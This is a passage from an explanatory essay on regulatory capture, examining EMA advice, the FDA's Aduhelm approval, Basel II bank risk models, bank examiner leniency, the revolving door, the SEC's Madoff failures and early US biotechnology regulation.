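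The timing of advice also suggests that it works by improving trials. Such advice should help most before the main trials begin, because a company halfway through a trial can't easily change what it is measuring. Of the 90 companies that asked beforehand, 78% followed the advice and 78% won approval. Of the 28 that asked while the trials were under way, both figures were 64%. However, companies that ask late may also be less well organised in other ways.

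### Why the effect of advice is probably smaller

Companies decided for themselves whether to change their trials, and those that did may have had more money, more experience or a better drug. A company that doubts its drug can beat an existing treatment has a reason to keep comparing it with a placebo, even if the agency advises against it. In the 2004–2007 applications, 84% of large companies followed the advice they received, but only 25% of small ones did. Companies developing drugs for rare diseases also followed it less often, perhaps because they could not find enough patients for the trial the agency wanted.

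Suppose 100 experienced companies and 100 inexperienced ones receive useless advice. Whether or not they follow it, 90% of the experienced companies and 40% of the inexperienced ones win approval. If 84% of the experienced companies and 25% of the inexperienced ones follow it, then 79% of all the followers win approval, against 49% of the rest, an odds ratio of nearly 4.

The European Medicines Agency's own figures are some evidence that this kind of sorting happened. Companies that followed the advice on trial design drew an average of 1.64 major objections about manufacturing quality and about laboratory and animal studies, against 4.25 for those that did not. Changing what a trial measures cannot fix a manufacturing problem, so the more likely explanation is that these companies were also better at other parts of drug development. The gap was proportionately smaller for objections about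 whether the drug worked, 2.66 against 3.91, although better trials should affect those most.

Company size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the study of earlier applications, size and following the advice each predicted approval when the researchers considered them together. But size is only a rough measure of a company's ability, and the study did not measure how good each drug was. Better trials probably account for some of the 45-point gap between 86% and 41%, but nobody knows how much.

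Officials might also favour designs they had recommended. Some members of the advice working party sit on the committee that decides applications, and they may be reluctant to find fault with a trial they helped to plan. The agency turned down seven of the 50 drugs whose makers had changed their designs and approved 12 whose makers had not, so approval does not depend only on following the advice. The agency could test for this bias by giving some applications to assessors who had no part in the advice and did not know whether the company had followed it.

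Such a comparison would be difficult to make with recent applications, because nearly every company now asks for advice. Basto, Karaya and Zwiers (2026), in *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union*, found that 55 of 60 applications for new cancer drugs between 2020 and 2025 had received advice. Those applications generally moved faster, but there were only five others to compare them with, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of advice. Basto and colleagues also work for a regulatory consultancy, and they left out applications that companies withdrew.

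### How the FDA and Biogen worked on Aduhelm

Aduhelm is a brand name for aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen, an American biotechnology company, began two large trials of identical design to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. Biogen stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee's interim analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. The complete data later showed a benefit in one trial but not in the other.

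That is weak evidence. In the earlier example, where 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones pass a test, one pass and one fail lower the chance that the product is good from 50% to 36%. Real trials that stop early are more complicated, but the example shows why a company in this position would normally need to run another trial.

Biogen went back to the FDA instead, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce that drew on more than 500,000 pages of documents. In May 2019 Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and there, in June, the agency and the company agreed to reanalyse the data together in a working group.

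Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over one year. Biogen's documents refer to a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". An FDA statistician concluded in September 2019 that the evidence did not meet the agency's standard. After the statisticians raised concerns, they received no more invitations to the working group.

The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and normally kept its own analysis separate from the company's. During drafting, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph written by the agency and move it into the company's section. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

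The advisers met in November 2020. Ten of the 11 members voted no on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Five voted yes on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug reduced amyloid, and six were uncertain. These votes are from HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department.

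In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also gave an unfavourable view of ordinary approval. Within three weeks the agency told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval instead. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For Aduhelm the substitute measure was amyloid, although Dunn had told the advisers the previous November that the agency was not using it that way. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 without asking the advisers about the new route, and three of them resigned.

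Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

### Whether contact won the approval

The FDA's case is stronger than this history might suggest. Its internal review in 2021 found "no evidence" that its dealings with Biogen before the application were inappropriate, and judged the extra effort consistent with policy on diseases that lack good treatments. The agency said it is its job "to frequently interact with companies" (Fortune, 2022). It told ABC News that the approval rested on its scientific evaluation of the data, and that it was already making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

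Several senior officials also defended the approval on scientific grounds. The directors of the FDA's drug centre, new drugs office and neuroscience office all supported accelerated approval, and the neuroscience office's clinical lead would have granted ordinary approval. Two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, later won ordinary approval, lecanemab after a confirmatory trial verified its benefit. The agency's judgment that removing amyloid could help patients now seems more plausible than it did in 2021, but this does not show that Aduhelm itself helped patients or that the review was sound.

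The same internal review found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the agency should not have used a joint document while its own offices disagreed. The House committees went further, pointing out that the FDA agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analyses needed to understand the results. That timing is consistent with contact winning the approval, but also with enthusiasm leading to the contact. Dunn had described one of the trials as possibly "a home run", and an official who believes that has a good reason to hold more meetings. Pressure for the first treatment that might slow the disease could have led to approval even with far fewer meetings.

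The documents therefore don't establish that the FDA would have refused Aduhelm if it had worked less closely with Biogen. They do show that the two worked on results that already existed, so their meetings could change only how officials interpreted the evidence. By the end, some of those officials were judging analyses they had helped to plan, which is a reason to doubt their judgement even if they had no wish to favour Biogen. By contrast, a company that changes its trial on the EMA's advice still has to run the trial, and the result may go against it.

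Biogen's contact with the FDA also failed to bring out the company's doubts. The trials had included only patients in the early stages of the disease, but the FDA proposed a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's. Some Biogen staff worried that the company had no evidence for later stages and might lose credibility. The committees found no sign that Biogen told the FDA this directly, and a company document recorded that there was "NO plan to push back". Biogen asked for a narrower label a month after the approval, following public criticism. People who favor long-term relationships between companies and regulators expect companies to share such worries with regulators they know well, but Biogen still had a strong commercial reason not to after more than 100 exchanges with the FDA.

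HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals, ten that interviewees had flagged as concerning and 14 that it picked at random. Only three raised concerns like those over Aduhelm, all from the flagged group. The number of meetings was not a reliable warning sign. Eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA approved over its reviewers' objections, had 18 recorded meetings, the most in the sample, but brigatinib, a cancer drug, had 15 and raised no concerns. Better warning signs were the agency relying on analyses outside the company's original plan, or approving a drug when its own reviewers or outside advisers thought the evidence too weak.

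### What remains when officials leave

The FDA cannot say how often its staff met Biogen. The inspector general found only five meetings from July 2019 to July 2020 in the drug's official file, while the House committees counted at least 40. Biogen kept the notes for many of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. Across the 24 drugs, half of the 152 meetings had full minutes, and for about a quarter the only record was a note that the meeting had taken place.

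Poor records make it hard to investigate a decision afterwards. They also hurt a company that acted on what an official told it, if that official has since left. The FDA cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025, and according to BioSpace's *Navigating the FDA After the Storm To Advance Drug Candidates* (2026), nearly 90% of the senior leaders who had been there a year earlier were gone. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reported in November that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions.

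The commissioner's post has been just as unstable. Marty Makary resigned in May 2026 after 13 months, and his stand-in, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (*HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would take over, again in an acting role. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job, and Gardner (*Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026) wrote that some analysts expected no full-time commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

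David Crean, chief business officer of the drug company MedicNova, told Pharmaceutical Executive in *Modern Communication Between FDA, Biotech, and Investors* (2026) that companies are pushing the FDA to confirm in writing what they agree in formal meetings and in its assessments of trial plans. He said spoken agreement still matters, but he also described how much institutional knowledge the agency had lost. This is one executive's account, though the incentive he describes is easy to understand.

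Suppose an official tells a company over coffee that a six-month trial will be enough. She then leaves, and her successor wants 12 months of data. If the company kept no minutes, nobody at the agency can confirm its account of the conversation. Minutes would let the company and the new official argue about the trial instead of what was said. Any friendship with the first official no longer helps once she has left, so relying on personal ties is unwise for a company whose drug will take ten years to develop, apart from any question of propriety.

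In BioCentury's *FDA, up close and personal*, former FDA adviser Peter Reikes takes a more reassuring view of the agency's turnover. He acknowledges that it has cut deeply into the agency's expertise, but argues that experienced career staff below the top provide continuity and fiercely guard their independence. He says companies should meet the agency early to clarify its requirements, not to negotiate the outcome, and cites Aduhelm as a case in which apparent closeness became a liability for both sides. If Reikes is right, changes at the top matter less to a company whose case follows the agency's established procedures than to one that was counting on an exception.

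Written advice can also become too influential. A regulatory consultant writing in BioSpace says that new reviewers tend to rely heavily on guidelines, some of them outdated, because they lack the experience to judge when a case needs something different. A company with an unusual drug may then find that the official who understood why the standard trial did not suit the drug has left. The company could have protected itself by having the minutes record that official's reasoning as well as her conclusion.

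The FDA told the HHS inspector general that it had updated its procedures for documenting dealings with outsiders, and the inspector general closed its recommendation on meeting records as implemented in May 2026. The same day, the inspector general closed a recommendation that the FDA had not adopted, which called for a council of senior officials to advise on the most contested accelerated approvals. The FDA had argued that the council would waste scarce resources and could prevent its members from later deciding a company's appeal. Better minutes would let a later investigator see how a review like Aduhelm's went wrong, but they would not have made the agency listen to its statisticians.

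## What bank supervision shows about company expertise and close ties

The FDA decides on most new drugs once, and its statisticians can rerun a company's analysis. Bank supervisors oversee the same companies for decades, and some of them work on site at the largest banks. Since the 2000s, they have also let many large banks calculate how much capital they need to cover losses. Banking is a good place to test whether expertise and close ties weaken oversight, because economists can compare what banks told their supervisors with what borrowers later did.

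### Why banks want less capital

Capital is money that a bank does not have to repay, mostly what shareholders have invested and profits the bank has kept. A bank might lend out €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose most of their money and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank cannot pay its depositors in full, and a deposit insurance fund or the taxpayer usually covers the gap.

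Shareholders have a reason to prefer a smaller capital cushion. A profit of €1 million is a 12.5% return on €8 million of capital but a 20% return on €5 million, and other people bear part of the extra risk. Supervisors therefore set a minimum level of capital.

The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from major economies, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. The rules, now known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital worth 8% of almost any loan to a company and less for safer categories such as mortgages. A loan to a struggling airline needed as much capital as a loan to the country's strongest manufacturer but earned more interest, so the rules made risky lending attractive.

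Basel II, which followed in 2004, was meant to fix this. It let large banks estimate, with their supervisor's permission, how likely each borrower was to default (fail to repay). A formula then turned the estimate into a capital requirement. This was reasonable, since a bank knows its borrowers and usually has more data and more statisticians than its supervisor. But it meant that banks were estimating the risks that determined their own capital requirements, and so their costs.

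### How a lower estimate cuts the requirement

The Basel II formula gives the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years:

Share defaulting = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

PD is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. For large companies, the rules set R at about 0.19 when PD is 1% and 0.21 when PD is 0.5%.

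The table covers €100 million of loans to similar companies, with an average of 2.5 years left to run. The bank can choose only the figure at the top of each column.

| Step | Bank reports a 1% chance of default | Bank reports 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default in the very bad year | €14.0 million | €9.8 million |
| Loss, if the bank never recovers 45% of each | €6.3 million | €4.4 million |
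| Loss beyond what the bank expects in an average year | €5.9 million | €4.2 million |
| Capital required, after an adjustment for the length of the loans | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |

If the true figure is 1%, a bank that reports 0.5% cuts its required capital by a quarter. With the same €7.4 million of capital, it could then lend €133 million instead of €100 million.

A supervisor would find this hard to catch. If the €100 million is spread over 200 companies, a bank that reports 0.5% expects one default a year, when the true expected number is two. But even if the bank's estimate were right, two or more defaults would occur in about a quarter of all years. Ten defaults over five years, instead of the expected five, would look suspicious, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the estimate were right. By then, though, the bank can usually point to a recession as the explanation.

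### What banks told their supervisors

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved their loans from fixed weights to their own models in stages, so the same company could have loans under both systems. The researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year, which removes most differences between borrowers. They found that the banks' models produced lower estimates of default and larger errors.

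The models predicted default rates that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Under the Basel formula, a bank that reports a default rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1.5% cuts its required capital by about a third. Loans that banks made under the model-based system also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the fixed weights, so banks held less capital against worse loans.

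The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk missing from the estimates. Underreporting was also greater at banks that gained more from it. Models built in good faith might have failed in the same way, because German banks adopted their models shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, and a model built on good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones. Neither the higher interest nor the pattern of underreporting proves intent at any one bank, since a bank can charge more for reasons other than the chance of default, but together they are difficult to explain as bad luck.

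Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under a single contract and each estimates that company's chance of default. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk. The same bank also reported lower risk when it had less capital, so consistent optimism at some banks doesn't fully explain the pattern. The effect was greater for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In their 2014 working paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, banks' estimates differed by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

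Plosser and Santos also compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans. Estimates from banks with plenty of capital explained the rates better than those from banks short of it. So the banks' expertise produced real information, but supervisors lost some of it when a bank was short of capital, which is when they most need it.

Banks can also disagree about risk in good faith. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined nine large US banks and found that their estimates for the same loans varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses confidential data from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and traces the disagreement partly to differences between credit models and partly to banks' incentives and private information. A single low estimate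 is therefore weak evidence that a bank is being dishonest, but supervisors have good reason to inspect a bank whose estimates fall whenever its capital runs short.

Supervisors can make this comparison with little extra work because they already hold the estimates. It is a form of verification, since no single bank controls what the others report. It doesn't work for loans that only one bank has made, such as most lending to small companies.

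*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the research, favors simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to everything a bank owns, however risky. A bank cannot shrink that requirement with a model, but it can again earn more by choosing riskier loans, the problem Basel II was meant to fix. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise that lets banks keep many of their models, but the models may not reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. If the standard requirement for the €100 million of company loans in the example is €8 million, the minimum would be €5.8 million, so a bank would still keep most of what it gained by reporting 0.5%.

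Officials can still use technical evidence from companies despite the German and American findings. Basel II was weak because each estimate a bank made directly affected its finances, and nobody outside the bank could tell for years whether the estimate was right. A drug company also gains from a favorable trial, but the result depends on how many patients recover, which the company can't choose.

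The 2025 review also concludes that banks have less room to exploit their models when there is more distance between them and their supervisors.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Common Dreams (2014) reports that Beim interviewed dozens of employees and that his results were to stay secret.

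Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture, which had become too averse to risk and too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pressed them to water down their findings to fit a consensus. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and to encourage them to do so.

The deference to banks fits what Kwak called cultural capture. The fear of bosses is an ordinary problem of large organizations and could arise in an agency that had no contact with banks. The two make each other worse, because an examiner who finds something wrong has to persuade both the bank and her own managers. The FDA statisticians who reviewed Aduhelm were in a similar position, since their own colleagues stopped inviting them to meetings.

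Beim's interviews are good evidence of what working at the agency was like, since people were describing their own employer to someone with no reason to flatter it. They are weaker evidence that closeness to banks caused the mistakes, because he had no second agency for comparison and supervisors around the world, some much more distant from their banks, also missed the crisis.

Advice of this kind is hard to follow. In 2010 Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over large banks, and the New York Fed hired new examiners. One of them, Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues. She said she lost her job in 2012 for refusing to change a finding about how Goldman Sachs handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied her claim. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014, a senator said that troubling reports from former employees suggested a return to "business as usual".

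### Two examiners for the same bank

Measuring examiners' leniency requires knowing what a stricter examiner would have found at the same bank. American law makes this comparison possible at many of the thousands of state-chartered banks, where state examiners alternate at fixed intervals with examiners from a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 (worst condition).

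*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two sets of ratings. Neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is, so a difference between the ratings should come from the examiners. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better.

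Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed the cuts by raising ratings more often. A bank's rating could worsen from 2 to 3 under federal examiners and return to 2 under state examiners with little change in its business. Banks also held more capital under federal examiners. They reported worse loans and lower profits, probably because the examiners made them admit losses they would otherwise have left out of their accounts.

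A tougher rating is not always more accurate, and the state regulators' association, CSBS (2012), wrote to the economists to object when the study first appeared. The best reply is in the 2013 version, where Agarwal and colleagues report that the more lenient a state's examiners were towards a bank, compared with federal examiners, the more likely the bank was to get into severe distress later.

The 2012 version named regulatory capture as a partial explanation for the leniency, along with the characteristics of supervisory staff. By 2013 the economists had settled on two other explanations. One was that state officials cared more about the local economy. If an examiner makes a town's only bank write off doubtful loans, local shops may be unable to borrow. The other was that states differed from the federal agencies in staff and money. The economists found no support for corruption as an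 explanation, including the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

The most careful study of lenient examiners attributes their leniency partly to goodwill towards a place and partly to a shortage of skills and money. Acquaintance may also have contributed, because officials who live near a bank's customers will hear more about them. Training and paying examiners better would remedy the shortage of skills whether or not they had friends at the bank.

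Rotating examiners is a useful precaution. Two examiners who answer to different governments are unlikely to have the same blind spots, and each knows that the other will soon read the same loan files. Australian agencies that kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies prosecuted less often. The American system keeps both sets of examiners familiar with the bank, so it avoids some of the loss of knowledge that comes with moving inspectors around.

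### Officials who go to work for banks

Officials can also have personal ties to the industry they oversee because they expect to work for it later. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 31% of the 994 listed financial firms that Shive and Forster studied had a director or senior executive who had once worked for a federal financial regulator. Critics of this revolving door fear that officials who want such jobs go easy on companies to show their interest, then use their inside knowledge to help the company that hires them.

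There are cases that fit this fear. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identified several in which the revolving door appeared to have helped firms hold off the agency, according to a watchdog group's report, POGO's *Revolving Regulators*. They included cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Ponzi scheme run by Allen Stanford. (A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones.)

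An ambitious official might also do the opposite, because law firms that defend companies against the SEC want lawyers who know how the agency builds a case. An SEC lawyer can best show this by winning difficult ones. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested these two predictions against each other. In the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, they traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007.

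Most of the evidence supported the second prediction. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, referring more cases to the Justice Department for possible criminal charges and naming chief executives as defendants more often. But deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of leniency.

A bigger problem is that the study includes only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg of POGO told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases get to court. An official who wants to please a future employer would do best to close the investigation early, when few people are watching. If she drops two of ten investigations and fights the other eight hard, she will look from the court records like one of the agency's toughest lawyers.

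Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) found that bank regulators lose staff to the private sector in booms and recruit in recessions, and that better-qualified staff leave sooner. More people moved into regulatory jobs when states were enforcing the rules intensively, which is the opposite of what the researchers would expect if officials were being lenient in exchange for private-sector jobs. This is only indirect evidence against such exchanges, because an agency with more cases to bring also needs to hire. They also found that very few former regulators spoke for companies at meetings about the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

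In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) used executives' careers from 2001 to 2015 to study what happens after a firm hires a former regulator. The firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day the hire was announced. Investors could have valued the recruit's connections at the agency, skill in managing risk, or both. But in the quarter after the hire, the firm's risk fell and its risk management activity increased, and the change was larger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors banks' risks directly. This looks more like firms paying for skill than for influence.

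After a bad examination, a bank might hire a former supervisor and cut its risks in the same quarter, so the hire may explain less of the reduction than it seems to. The study also doesn't look at how former supervisors behaved as regulators. A supervisor could have been lenient for years and then become an excellent risk manager.

If former officials do bring influence, large banks get more of it. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and contacts an official builds up in government. Small banks then compete with rivals that understand the rules better and have more contacts in government, even if no official does favors.

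In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) fairly call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. The evidence does rule out the idea that most officials soften their work to please future employers, because lawyers who later joined defense firms were more aggressive in court. The remaining risk is in decisions that leave little trace, such as which complaint to pursue. A ban on taking certain jobs does not address those decisions, but requiring staff to record their reasons for closing a case would.

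### Markopolos and Madoff

Bernard Madoff, who had chaired the Nasdaq stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees, ran the largest Ponzi scheme ever discovered. When he confessed in December 2008, the SEC had been receiving warnings for 16 years. Its inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out why nobody had acted. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) presents the findings, which Kotz (2009) summarized for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*.

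The best warning about Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, who sent versions of it to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and use options contracts to limit losses if prices fell. Markopolos argued that the returns were impossibly steady and that Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed.

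The argument about options takes very little knowledge of finance to follow. If a man says he protects $20 billion of shares with options, but all the options of that type in existence would protect only $10 billion, his claim is false. An official could have checked this without understanding the rest of his strategy.

The SEC's staff were skeptical of Markopolos almost from the start. One wrote in an email that he was on "a fishing expedition" and lacked the detailed understanding of Madoff's operations "that we do", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). But much of what the staff knew about those operations had come from Madoff. They were confident because they were familiar with him, and nobody had checked whether what they knew was true.

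Madoff's standing helped him. According to *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, a summary of the inspector general's report by the lawyer Posner, Madoff dropped names and told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. A senior examiner in Washington reminded one of them that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful, person". Enforcement staff thought he did not fit the profile of someone who would run a Ponzi scheme.

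The staff also lacked the skills to judge the accusation. Many were lawyers with little experience of trading in shares or options. One team looked for front-running (trading ahead of a client's order to profit from it) because its supervisor said that was his crew's area of expertise. Kotz told senators that being a smart generalist was not enough and that the staff "didn't have the skills to match up with him", The Washington Times (2009) reported.

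Even so, an inexperienced team could have exposed the fraud by asking an outside party whether the trades had happened. Kotz's experts called this the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme. The staff came close to taking this step five times over two investigations and three examinations.

| Inquiry | Outside source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Depository Trust Company, which records who holds shares | Got its records from Madoff instead of from the company |
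| 2004–2005, first examination | NASD, the brokers' own regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data and never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| 2004–2005, second examination | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
| Investigation from 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on the date in question, and took no further steps |
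| Investigation from 2006 | European firms that Madoff said he traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

According to Kotz, the request that examiners never sent during the first examination would have produced the data needed to reveal the scheme. Private firms with no legal power to demand documents had seen the same red flags and decided not to invest.

The Madoff case is hard to explain by personal ties. An SEC official had a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz found no evidence that this influenced the examinations. He also did not find that anyone who worked on them had an improper connection with the family, or that senior officials interfered. Madoff seems to have gained more from his reputation, which the staff had absorbed without meeting him socially and which a rule against friendships would not have changed.

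The case is just as hard to square with the view that a good argument will win. Markopolos was right and specific, and he tried three times, but he was asking people who could not assess his reasoning to prefer it to the word of a man whose name they knew. Still, one dramatic failure does not show how often officials are right to dismiss an accuser. Agencies get many complaints about respectable firms, and some come from cranks or competitors.

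Madoff also told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. Each inquiry that failed to verify his trades made his record look cleaner to the next investor. A record of passing inspections is good evidence only if the inspections were thorough, so an official who inherits such a record should find out what her predecessors checked.

Kotz was considering requiring examiners to confirm a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud. Examiners would have to do this no matter how highly they thought of the firm or how little they understood its strategy. The requirement would probably have covered both the 2004 and 2005 examinations of Madoff. For investigations like the one that began in 2006, Kotz was considering only guidance on what staff should confirm with independent parties.

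## What happened when biotechnology companies asked to be regulated

Some investors trusted Madoff because the SEC had examined him. In the 1980s, companies that were altering the genes of crops also hoped federal oversight would earn them public trust, though by honest means, because they expected shoppers to be wary of the new foods. Their history raises the separate questions of whether regulators were right to be confident in the companies and whether anyone else came to share that confidence.

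### Why Monsanto wanted rules

*Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times investigation, describes how four executives of Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited the White House in late 1986 and asked Vice President George Bush for federal rules. The Reagan administration was cutting regulation, and Monsanto had no modified food to sell yet, but the executives feared that without rules the public might become too nervous to accept the technology.

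Monsanto had been lobbying for some time. EPA head William Ruckelshaus had doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. People who attended an early meeting said he gave way only after Monsanto executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings.

Companies also wanted to know which rules applied to them, since many older laws might have covered modified crops. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*, the industry told Washington it was getting stuck in regulatory quicksand. Large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but the former Monsanto executives stressed public confidence.

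They did not expect regulation alone to win that confidence. A Monsanto planning draft from October 1986 proposed inviting environmental and consumer groups to serve as regular advisers. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, thought winning people over would take at least a decade.

### How the 1986 framework divided the work

The White House set out its policy in the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which its Office of Science and Technology Policy published in June 1986. The framework created no new law or agency. Officials would regulate a product according to its use, regardless of whether a breeder had made it by crossing plants or by moving genes. The FDA would oversee most foods, the EPA would oversee pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would oversee plants that might harm farming.

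Three agencies could therefore regulate a single crop. If a company gave corn a gene for making its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture would oversee the field trials, the EPA would evaluate the insecticide, and the FDA would handle labeling and any other questions about the food.

Because the framework used existing laws, agencies could start at once with rules that companies already knew. But the framework also included a promise that companies would have to show an agency that a product was safe before selling it, and food law did not fully support that promise. A company needs the FDA's approval for a new food additive, unless experts generally recognize the substance as safe. It does not need approval for a new whole food, so the first companies to sell kiwi fruit in the United States did not have to ask for it. Nobody had yet settled whether the law should treat a tomato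 with an added gene as a whole food or as an additive.

### A tomato reviewed in public

Calgene, a small company in Davis, California, forced the FDA to decide. It had developed the Flavr Savr tomato by inserting a reversed copy of one of the tomato's own genes. The reversed copy suppressed an enzyme that softens the fruit, so growers could leave the tomato to ripen on the vine. Calgene also added a marker gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, to identify which plant cells had taken up the new DNA. The marker raised the harder safety question, because harmful bacteria might conceivably acquire the resistance.

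In August 1991 Calgene asked the FDA to confirm that its tomato was subject to the same rules as any other tomato. James Maryanski, the agency's food biotechnology specialist, said in an oral history, FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2006), that Calgene expected the public to find genetic engineering hard to accept and wanted the FDA's backing. He thought many people in the food industry would have called the company naive. Calgene later went further and asked the FDA to review the enzyme made by the tomato's marker gene as a food additive, a category that must meet the agency's strictest standard for food.

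The FDA had never reviewed a whole food of this kind, so it had no list of tests to give Calgene. Scientists from the agency and the company worked out the tests together. FDA's *Calgene, Inc.; Availability of Letter Concluding Consultation* (1994) records that the agency also published Calgene's request and invited comments. Before its outside advisers met in April 1994, the agency released its own scientists' conclusions. A press officer told BioWorld that he knew of no earlier public document giving the scientists' views.

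FDA scientists spent about two days presenting Calgene's data to the advisers. The agency had added specialists in gene transfer to the panel. Andrew Kimbrell, an opponent of the technology, testified that the FDA's rules would not require companies to prove such foods safe. Most of the advisers judged the tomato safe. In May the FDA told Calgene that the tomato did not differ significantly from varieties that people had long eaten safely. It approved the enzyme separately.

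Maryanski said public inquiries dropped off after these meetings, which suggests that open review can reassure people. But the tomato was also easy to accept because shoppers could see it and it offered them better flavor in winter, while most later modified crops mainly helped farmers. Calgene sold it only briefly because the company had trouble growing and marketing fresh tomatoes, so there was little time to learn whether shoppers would have kept buying it.

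### What a voluntary consultation certifies

The general policy was already in place by then. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced that modified foods would not face "unnecessary regulation". Monsanto's new managers had dropped the slow strategy of consulting critics and wanted fewer barriers. Under the policy, the FDA would presume that most added proteins were safe if they closely resembled proteins already in food. It would require approval only for unfamiliar or doubtful ones, and encouraged companies to consult it before selling a new crop.

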